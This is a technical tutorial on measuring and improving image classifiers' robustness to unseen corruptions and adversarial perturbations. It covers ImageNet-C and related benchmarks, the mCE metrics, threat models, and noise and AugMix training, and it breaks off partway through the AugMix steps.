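# Training and testing image classifiers against unseen corruptions and adversarial perturbations

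## What it means to tolerate a corruption the classifier has not seen

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Most classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label from the pixel values using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These networks are often very accurate on clean photographs, but their accuracy can fall sharply when the photograph is noisy or out of focus, when snow hides part of the scene, or when someone has altered the image on purpose. Human vision is much less affected by such changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, even in combinations that are new to them.

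Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when the image changes. Some research on it deals with accidental damage from the camera, the weather or the image file, and the rest deals with changes that an attacker picks because they make the classifier fail. Robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to the other, according to *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), and robustness to an attacker is much harder to achieve.

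### Training by minimising a loss

To train a classifier f, engineers collect N images x₁, …, x_N together with their correct labels y₁, …, y_N. They choose a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which gives a small number when the classifier's output fits the label and a large number when it does not. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one. It is of little use for guiding small adjustments, because nudging a parameter usually leaves every answer as it was. Engineers therefore train with smoother losses such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A training algorithm then changes the parameters step by step so as to lower the average loss:

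(1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

This is usually called empirical risk minimisation, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) starts from it. The average over N images stands in for the average over the whole population they came from, which generally works for new images from the same population. But every term in the sum is the loss on a training image. If none of those images contains fog, the sum does not directly constrain how the classifier labels a foggy street, and two settings of the parameters with the same training loss can behave quite differently on foggy images.

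### Corruptions, types and severities

A corruption is a function c that turns an image x into an altered image c(x) with the same correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich trace many of their corruptions to ordinary causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors can produce impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour), a fast-moving camera causes motion blur, and frost forms when ice crystals coat the lens. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruption types in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

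*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses "type" for the mechanism of the damage and "severity" for its strength. Severity usually runs from 1 to 5. The same type and severity can still produce different damage, since a fog program, for example, can draw a different cloud for each image.

The label must stay correct, which limits how severe a corruption can be, since enough noise will hide any object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that strength often obscures the object, and misclassifying an object that nobody can make out is not evidence of a weak classifier.

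### What "unseen" can mean

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of corruption robustness that requires the training data to contain none of the test corruptions. How difficult the test is for the classifier depends on how much the test corruptions differ from what the training images contained.

The smallest departure from the training corruptions is a familiar corruption at a new severity. For example, engineers might train a classifier on faint Gaussian noise and test it on heavy Gaussian noise. The mechanism is the same, but the pixel errors are larger.

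A new type of corruption within a familiar family is a larger step. *BIRD* (2025), a work on passing robustness from one network to another, made the first network robust to a list of corruptions that covered all four families. It then tested the second network on one unlisted corruption from each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation. These were new types but not new families. Speckle noise, for example, was not on the list, but Gaussian, shot and impulse noise were.

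A corruption from a new family works by a different mechanism from anything in training, as when a classifier trained on noise and blur is tested on snow. The borders between families are partly a matter of convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich list elastic deformation, which stretches small regions of the image, as a digital corruption, whereas *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* groups it with geometric changes, alongside rotation and shear. Brightness is a weather corruption in the results table of Hendrycks and Dietterich and a digital one in the survey by Wang and colleagues. A claim that a classifier copes with "a new family" can therefore depend on how one corruption was categorized, and it means little without lists of the training and test corruptions. Corruptions from a new family are also not necessarily harder to handle. For example, light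 fog from a new family may do less harm than severe noise of a type the classifier trained on.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack unforeseen if the classifier was not trained on it. The paper argues that defenders should expect such attacks because adversaries adapt.

### Average case and worst case

Three quantities measure how well a classifier f performs. P denotes probability over the images x that the classifier might receive, each with correct label y. The last column gives the value of each quantity for a toy case with ten allowed corruptions, all equally likely. In this case, the classifier is right on every clean image and under nine of the corruptions, but it misclassifies every image under the tenth.

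| Quantity | Formula | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | P(f(x) = y) | 100% |
| Average corruption accuracy | the expectation over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y) | 90% |
| Worst-case accuracy | P(f(c(x)) = y for every allowed c) | 0% |

Average-case robustness means a high value in the second row, and worst-case robustness means a high value in the third. Both figures are correct for the same classifier, since 90 percent measures how often it is right when the corruption is chosen at random, and zero measures how often it is right no matter which corruption is applied.

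In the third row, it matters whether the worst corruption is chosen separately for each image or once for all images. Suppose each of the ten corruptions fools the classifier on a different tenth of the images. Average accuracy is still 90 percent, and worst-case accuracy is still zero, because for each image some corruption works. The formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich print for adversarial robustness uses the one change that does the most damage across all images. This classifier would score 90 percent by that formula, since no single corruption brings accuracy any lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) places the search for the worst change inside the average, so the attacker chooses a new change for each image. Worst-case accuracy in the table follows this second convention.

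A classifier can do well on average and badly in the worst case, and the geometry of its errors helps to show how. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the error set, the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a random clean image lies farther than some distance ε from it. An error set can take up a tiny share of the space, so that randomly corrupted images seldom fall in it, and still pass close to nearly every clean image.

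Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure than average accuracy, for which a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough. Random draws reveal almost nothing about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester can try every corruption when there are only ten, but there are far too many small pixel changes to try them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each may move by up to 8 brightness levels either way, there are about 17 to the power of 150,528 altered versions. Testers instead use an attack, which is a search for a harmful change, and report robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after it. Because the search can miss harmful changes, robust accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case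 accuracy, and a better attack can lower the reported figure.

Each quantity has a counterpart in training. Augmentation minimises the loss averaged over random changes to each training image, while adversarial training aims to minimise the loss under the worst allowed change to each image. Robey and colleagues propose a position in between, which counts an image as an error only if more than a share ρ of the allowed changes fool the classifier. In the toy case, a tolerance ρ of 0.1 counts every image as a success, and a tolerance of 0.05 counts every image as a failure. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the trouble in worst-case training, which overcompensates for them and so loses accuracy on clean images. This argument is good when changes occur by chance, but much weaker when an attacker searches for the rare ones.

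### Accident, adversary and threat model

Unlike the weather, an adversary's choice of perturbation may depend on the classifier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains how this affects defence. If an attacker follows a fixed procedure that ignores the classifier, the altered images come from a stable distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure uses the classifier's parameters, retraining the classifier also changes the attack, so the defender has no stable distribution to sample from.

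An attacker and a natural event can produce the same image. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign lying on the ground, which either wind or a vandal with no knowledge of machine learning could have knocked over. A self-driving car has to deal with both cases, but the vandal changes how often signs fall and where.

A claim of robustness to an attacker needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a particular one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, stresses that success rates under different threat models are not comparable.

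The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's design, its parameters and the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attack, following an old principle in cryptography that a method should stay secure after its workings become public.

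### Small changes and visible ones

Much of the research on attacks uses an lp bound to cap the size of the attacker's change to an image. An l-infinity bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value. An l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The two measures can rank changes in opposite orders. Raising all 150,528 values of the image above by one level gives an l-infinity size of 1 and an l2 size of about 388, while altering one value by 200 levels gives 200 on both measures. An adversarial perturbation is a change within such a bound that somebody computes to make a particular classifier err.

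An lp bound is attractive because it is exact, which makes finding the worst case a definite mathematical problem. If the bound is small enough, a person would give every allowed image the same label as the original. But lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it is a large change under any lp measure. They also note that two images at the same l2 distance from an original can look very different from each other.

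Few attackers need to be subtle either. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream and will tolerate cropping or an added border. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no compelling example. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples on which the detector's image classifier was uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) treats such visible edits, or obfuscations, as a more common threat than lp-bounded changes. An attacker can also choose the parameters of an ordinary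 corruption, such as fog, to defeat a particular classifier, which makes it an adversarial corruption.

Tests with lp-bounded perturbations are still useful to a defender, mostly when the classifier fails them. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a classifier will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, while one that passes may still fail under those models.

### Which quantity a user needs

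Clean accuracy is enough only when images arrive in the same condition as the training set, such as those from a fixed camera under steady factory lighting. For a roadside camera in bad weather, average corruption accuracy is the natural measure if each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs locally. Hendrycks and Dietterich define their average using the real-world frequency of each corruption. If the harmful corruption in the toy case appeared in one in a thousand corrupted images instead of one in ten, the average would be 99.9 percent.

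A sensor failure is also accidental, but accuracy averaged over many corruption types doesn't show how well the classifier will work on images from the damaged camera. Once a row of pixels goes dead, every image from that camera has the same fault until somebody replaces the part. The camera's owner therefore needs the accuracy under that one corruption, averaged over images. A buyer who can't tell which part will fail needs the lowest such accuracy among the likely faults.

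Worst-case accuracy is useful even when nobody is attacking. Engineers testing a self-driving car's vision system can use a strong attack to search a stated set of changes for failures. If the attack finds none, a random change from that set is unlikely to cause one. Content filters do face attackers, because a person whose upload is blocked can crop the image, recolour it and try again, and needs to get through only once. The operator therefore needs worst-case accuracy over all the edits that leave the content recognisable to its intended audience.

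## Setting up a held-out test and computing the score

Engineers can't test a classifier on every kind of damage it will meet, so they estimate its accuracy from a sample of corruption types. The estimate applies to unseen corruptions only if the types in the final test played no part in building the classifier. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the corruptions that the classifier is likely to meet in use. For a roadside camera, these might include sensor noise at night, motion blur, fog, rain on the lens and heavy compression.
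2. Divide the list by type into training, validation and held-out sets. All severities of a type go into the same set, because training on faint fog also teaches a classifier something about thick fog. To test tolerance to a new family, hold out every type in that family.
3. Fix the severities, and check that people can still name the object at the highest one.
4. Train on the training types. Use the validation types for every choice that depends on a score, such as how strongly to augment the images or which of several networks to keep.
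5. Run the held-out test once, on photographs that are also new to the classifier, and publish the error for every type and severity.

Engineers who change the classifier after seeing the result need new held-out types for a fair second test, because the old ones have influenced the design. They can still average the score over several training runs if they fix the number of runs in advance.

### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C

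Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its 15 corruption types at five severities give 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. A shared test set makes it harder for researchers to pick the corruptions that suit their own method. Each family also has an extra type for validation:

| Family | Test types | Validation type |
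|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Colour saturation |

Hendrycks and Dietterich tell researchers not to train on the 15 corruption types used in the test, and to state clearly whether they have done so. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary augmentation by cropping and mirroring.

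This rule still permits training on corruptions similar to the test types. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, and tuning on Gaussian blur gives some guidance about defocus blur. A good score is therefore better evidence that a classifier tolerates new types of corruption than that it tolerates new families. Researchers later built ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C from different corruptions to test classifiers on less familiar ones.

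Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same approach to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It takes much less compute to run than ImageNet-C.

To build MNIST-C, a test set of corrupted handwritten digits, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, dropping those that looked alike or affected networks in the same way. They gave each type a single severity, strong enough to cause errors but weak enough to leave the digit readable. Some types, including rotation, a dotted line across the digit and a vertical stripe of inverted pixels, have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. A simple network that classified 99.2 percent of clean digits correctly averaged 91.2 percent on MNIST-C. That average includes the clean digits as a sixteenth condition, and without them it is 90.7 percent.

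### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 56.5 percent of ImageNet-C images with altered brightness and 92.3 percent of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption.

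Let E(s, c) be the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error (CE) for type c is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower scores are better. The relative corruption error compares how much the errors rise above the clean error rates, E₀ for the classifier and A₀ for AlexNet:

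Relative CE(c) = [(E(1, c) − E₀) + … + (E(5, c) − E₀)] / [(A(1, c) − A₀) + … + (A(5, c) − A₀)]

The relative mCE is the average of this quantity over the 15 corruption types. The example below shows the calculation for one type, using invented error rates on corrupted images.

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 53 |
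| AlexNet | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 79 |

The errors on corrupted images, summed over the five severities, are 265 for the network and 395 for AlexNet, so the corruption error is 265/395, or 67.1 percent. The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's clean error at every severity. This leaves 265 − 120 = 145 for the network and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 145/177.5, or 81.7 percent.

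Hendrycks and Dietterich print the relative formula without the inner brackets. A reader who subtracts each clean error only once would get 68.6 percent, but Hendrycks and Dietterich's published scores are consistent with subtracting it at every severity. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) includes the brackets in its version for medical images.

The two figures differ because the network is already better than AlexNet on clean images. Its clean error is 55.2 percent of AlexNet's, which lowers its corruption error at every severity. The relative figure counts only the error that corruption adds. This averages 29 points for the network and 35.5 points for AlexNet, so the network's advantage is smaller by this measure.

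mCE and relative mCE can lead to different conclusions. In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7 percent but a relative mCE of 105.0 percent. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in corruption robustness between AlexNet and ResNet came from better clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6 percent against 23.9) but a lower mCE (73.4 percent) and a lower relative mCE (92.8 percent).

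Relative mCE is a poor guide on its own. A classifier that guesses at random scores zero, because corruption can't make it worse. The ratio also becomes unstable when AlexNet's error barely rises. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to AlexNet's error. For that corruption, SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 percent, compared with an ordinary corruption error of 134 percent.

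Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruption types different weights. An extra point of error on brightness raises mCE about 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise, since AlexNet does better on brightness. These weights do not reflect how often each corruption occurs in use, so an operator who knows the local frequencies should weight the raw errors by them instead.

### Faults in the test and their signs

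Mu and Gilmer measured how much training on the test corruptions can inflate a score. They took a network trained on clean digits, continued its training on all but one of their 31 corruptions, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption was 91.7 percent, up 1.3 points from 90.4 percent before the extra training. When they trained on all 31 corruptions, average accuracy rose 7.6 points, to 98.0 percent.

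This fault shows up as a high score on the usual test set and a much lower score on types of corruption or perturbation added afterwards. Choosing the best of many networks by test score is a milder form of the same fault, and the gap it leaves may be too small to notice. Recording which types influenced which decisions is therefore better protection than looking for a gap.

A good average can also hide failure on one type of corruption. Mu and Gilmer tested a network already trained on adversarial perturbations. It averaged 78.9 percent accuracy on MNIST-C but got only 10.4 percent of brightened digits right, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

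An average can rise while accuracy on some types falls sharply. In the experiment that left out one type at a time, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 75.4 percent on striped digits and from 96.0 to 85.4 percent on rescaled digits. The average over the 15 MNIST-C types still rose, because accuracy on shifted digits went from 56.3 to 87.4 percent. Without the shifted digits, the average fell from 93.1 to 92.5 percent. The mCE on ImageNet-C has the same weakness, since a 45-point rise in the corruption error for one type adds only three points to it. Step 5 requires the scores for each type because these drops are visible only there.

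Testing on too few kinds of corruption can also hide the harm a method does. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added a denoising program in front of ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1 percent. They think the program probably removed fine detail from images with other kinds of corruption, which cancelled the gains on noise, so a test with only noise would have missed the problem.

If the highest severity destroys the label, every classifier can only guess, which gives an error of 99.9 percent on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Replacing both severity-5 errors in the worked case with that figure raises the corruption error from 67.1 to 71.2 percent, although the network is no worse on readable images. When the label is destroyed, networks that differ clearly at lower severities will have nearly the same error at the highest one. The same pattern could also mean that the images are readable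 but hard for all current networks, so people have to look at them. Mu and Gilmer did so and found that most of the digits their simple network got wrong were easy for a person to read.

Severity numbers can also be misleading. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much corruption programs change an image at each severity level. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is given in decibels and falls as the squared differences between pixels grow. For ImageNet-C's elastic deformation, PSNR was 14.4 and 12.8 decibels at severities 1 and 2 but between 18 and 19 at severities 3 to 5, so by this measure the two lowest levels changed the image most.

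The same corruption name and severity number can also describe different amounts of damage. Gaussian blur at severity 1 gave 27.5 decibels in the ImageNet-C version but 50 in a program from image-quality research. Becker and colleagues report a value of 50 when an image is practically unchanged, and five of the 24 corruptions in the image-quality set stayed at that value at every severity. A classifier tested on such images would appear to tolerate the corruption perfectly. An error that equals the clean error at all five levels, or that falls as severity rises, is therefore a reason to inspect the program.

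However, PSNR can't replace a test of the classifier. Brightness at severity 3 has a PSNR of 12.9 decibels, a much larger pixel change than JPEG compression, at 26.7 decibels, yet AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on any other ImageNet-C corruption. So Becker and colleagues use their measurements to describe a corruption's strength, not to predict its difficulty.

Resizing or compressing a test image can alter the damage before the image reaches the network. For example, averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the standard deviation of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Compressing it again can smooth the noise or add new artefacts. Two laboratories that resize at different stages may therefore get different scores for the same network.

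Changes in image processing, such as resizing, should mostly affect the scores for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and affect brightness less. To detect them, engineers can test a network that has published results using their own image processing and compare the scores for each corruption type. If they can't reproduce the published scores, they also shouldn't divide their own errors by the published AlexNet figures. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply versions of ImageNet-C at several image sizes, which avoids some of the resizing.

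### A test suite for a special domain

ImageNet-C is a poor match for some uses. For example, it includes snow, which doesn't occur in microscope images, but not air bubbles or stain deposits, which do. Di Salvo and colleagues built MedMNIST-C for 12 medical datasets covering nine kinds of imaging, and chose the corruptions for each from published accounts of what goes wrong with the equipment used. Skin images, for example, can have black corners from the dermatoscope (the magnifier doctors use to examine skin) or characters overlaid by the camera. Ultrasound images get speckle noise, and X-rays get several types of noise and changes in brightness. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation.

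Di Salvo and colleagues also changed the score to use balanced error, which averages the error over the classes. If 95 percent of patients are healthy, a classifier that labels every patient healthy has an ordinary error of only 5 percent but a balanced error of 50 percent. They then divided by AlexNet's balanced error, as in ImageNet-C.

A robustness ranking from one domain may not hold in another. ResNet-50 clearly beats AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but on MedMNIST-C it was the least robust of five networks, with a normalised balanced error of 131.5 percent. Its balanced accuracy fell from 75.4 percent on clean images to 56.2 percent on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's fell from 78.7 to 62.9 percent. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets may explain the reversal.

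The same corruption programs can produce training images, which makes the split by type especially important. Di Salvo and colleagues measured the benefit in AUC, a score of how well a classifier ranks true cases above false ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on the test corruptions raised the average AUC by 9.2 points, but the gain was only 4.0 points when they held out each family of corruptions in turn. RandAugment, a general method that applies random image changes, gained 3.9 points without any medical knowledge, although its changes to brightness and contrast resemble some of the test corruptions. Even so, the 9.2-point figure greatly overstates what the medical corruptions add when the test family is new.

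Engineers starting their own list of corruptions can use the taxonomy by Becker and colleagues to check for gaps. It classifies each corruption by its main cause and its visible effect. The cause may be the environment, the sensor or lens, image processing and compression, or data transfer through the system. The effects include noise, blur, colour changes and obstruction. Combining cause and effect gives 12 groups.

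Separating corruptions by cause matters because ones that look alike can behave differently. Blur from a badly focused lens varies with the distance to the object, motion blur depends on the exposure time, and blur from image-processing software is often uniform across the picture. Testing a classifier on only one of these gives little information about how it handles the others.

The 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into eight of the taxonomy's groups, and the validation corruption for colour saturation adds a ninth. The remaining groups cover objects that block the view, data transfer faults, and video effects that unfold over time, such as flicker. The operator of a roadside camera would probably want to add a dirty lens and a faulty cable to the test list. The operator would also need to set realistic severities, which the taxonomy does not supply.

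Becker and colleagues advise researchers to report which program made the corruptions, its severity settings, which group each corruption belongs to, how they selected the images and how they measured the strength of the damage. When corruptions are combined, their order also matters, since blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. They demonstrated the taxonomy on object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them, and did not test it on classification. They also describe their groups as a convention, because some corruptions have more than one cause.

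### Reporting several kinds of robustness together

Even a thorough corruption test covers only one kind of robustness. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) proposes testing each classifier on clean images, corrupted images, adversarial perturbations, objects from unknown classes, and meaningless images such as random pixels.

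The benchmark scores all five kinds of image with the same measure. A classifier rejects an image if its confidence is below a threshold, which is set so that the classifier accepts 95 percent of the clean images it labels correctly. A decision counts as correct if the classifier accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image it would have labelled wrongly. For unknown objects and meaningless images, only rejection is correct. The final score is the average over the five kinds.

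In a later version of the work, Spratling applied this test to networks taken in November 2024 from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Three of the networks for CIFAR-10 had these percentages of right decisions:

| Trained to withstand | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown objects | Meaningless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (ResNet-18) | 93.3 | 89.7 | 19.7 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 62.7 |
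| l2 perturbations (WideResNet-70-16) | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
| l-infinity perturbations (WideResNet-94-16) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The mean of 77.4 percent was the best of any network in the comparison, and every network did poorly on at least one kind of image. The three networks in the table are within three points of each other on corrupted images but differ by almost 67 points on adversarial images, so a corruption score alone would hardly distinguish them.

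These percentages are not comparable with ordinary accuracy, because they also credit a classifier for rejecting images it would have mislabelled. A standard ResNet-18 labelled 74.6 percent of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly but scored 80.9 percent on Spratling's measure. The mean also gives equal weight to all five kinds of image, which suits few real uses. Unknown objects may never appear on a closed production line but will constantly appear in images sent to an upload filter, so a buyer should compare the columns that match the intended use before the mean.

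## Training on simulated corruptions

A program can add noise, blur or fog to millions of photographs, so engineers who expect damaged images usually simulate the damage during training. This works very well for the simulated corruption. Whether it helps with other corruptions depends on the method, and early results were discouraging.

### Networks that learned one noise and failed on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted images and tested them on other distortions. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people could take the same test. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25 percent.

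Nine networks were each trained from scratch on one type of image, one on ordinary colour photographs and the other eight on distortions such as low contrast, blur, rotation or noise. Each network trained on a distortion beat the human observers by a wide margin on that distortion. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and made performance worse in others.

The failure to generalize was clearest between two types of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did little better than chance when tested on the other.

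Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks improved on a few unfamiliar distortions, but they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 100, which may explain most of the improvement. The researchers also trained two networks, each on every image type except one of the two noises. Both became accurate on the eight types they were trained on but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise, compared with above 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

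This test was demanding because the images with uniform noise were also grey, with their contrast cut to 30 percent. A network that had never trained on them therefore faced an unfamiliar combination of changes as well as an unfamiliar type of noise.

### Tuned Gaussian and speckle noise

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from noise. They took a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify clean ImageNet photographs and continued its training, which is known as fine-tuning. The training algorithm adjusts the network after each batch, a small group of images, and they prepared the batches as follows:

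1. Scale the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Leave half the images in the batch clean.
3. In the other half, add an independent random number to every pixel value. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
4. Clip any result below 0 or above 1, and train on the whole batch with the original labels.

On average, the loss for an image x with label y is:

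½ × ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ × E[ℓ(f(clip(x + δ)), y)]

Here δ is the noise and E is the average over random draws of δ. The best σ was about 0.5, which is half the distance from black to white. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, and clean accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 percent.

The 10.2-point rise overstates the improvement on unseen corruptions, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test types and two others resemble it. On the 12 types outside the noise family, accuracy rose by 4.8 points, from 42.3 to 47.1 percent. Even this figure may be slightly too high, since Rusak and colleagues chose σ using ImageNet-C scores.

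They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger where the image is brighter and is not among the 15 test types. Accuracy reached 46.4 percent after only ten epochs. The scores for each type imply a gain of about two points on corruptions other than noise, so most of the improvement was on the other noise types.

Speckle training raised accuracy on impulse noise, which is close to salt-and-pepper noise, from 24 to 49 percent. Geirhos and colleagues had found no such transfer between noises. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used far stronger distortions. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, without reserving half of each batch for clean images. When Rusak and colleagues tried Gaussian training from scratch, they got worse results than from fine-tuning, so the strength of the noise may be only part of the explanation.

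### Why noise training does little for fog

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on defocus blur from 39 to 47 percent, but left accuracy on contrast at 39 percent and lowered accuracy on fog from 46 to 44 percent. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a similar pattern and explained it in terms of frequency.

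A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it overwhelms the fine detail first. Many kinds of blur also damage fine detail, but fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies.

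Ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies. People could barely see anything in these images, yet the networks classified about half of them correctly. Yin and colleagues proposed that noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to use low frequencies instead. It then tolerates damage to fine detail but makes more errors when fog or a contrast change alters the low frequencies.

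They tested this idea in several ways:

- They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same l2 size, and recorded the error at each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest ones.
- They added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.
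- They put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, without any noise training. Accuracy rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast, as it does after noise training.

The filter result is the most direct evidence because filtering changes which frequencies the network can use and doesn't introduce the other effects that noise training might have.

Yin and colleagues also measured how much of each corruption lies at high frequencies:

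high-frequency share = ‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

H keeps only the high frequencies, and the double bars denote the l2 norm. On CIFAR-10-C, training with noise generally helped more when this share was larger.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on fog itself fell from 96.1 to 90.9 percent at severity 1, and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent at severity 5. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the harm to the loss of natural image statistics. Matching the average strength also leaves out how waves line up to form banks of fog and how fog washes out the scene behind it. Frequency analysis can therefore show that noise training probably won't help with fog, but it can't provide a substitute for fog in training.

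Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, a set of colour changes and geometric operations that its developers had tuned for clean accuracy. It improved accuracy on nearly every corruption type in CIFAR-10-C, which suggested that training on a wide variety of image changes could avoid the trade-off.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built variety into the training images by combining simple operations at random. They thought that networks trained on a fixed corruption tend to memorise it. A long chain of operations gives more variety, but it can also distort an image until it no longer looks realistic. AugMix uses several short chains and blends the results with the original:

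1. Build three chains, each with one to three operations such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels (posterising). Choose the operations and their strengths at random.
2. Apply each chain to the original image x, then average the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original.
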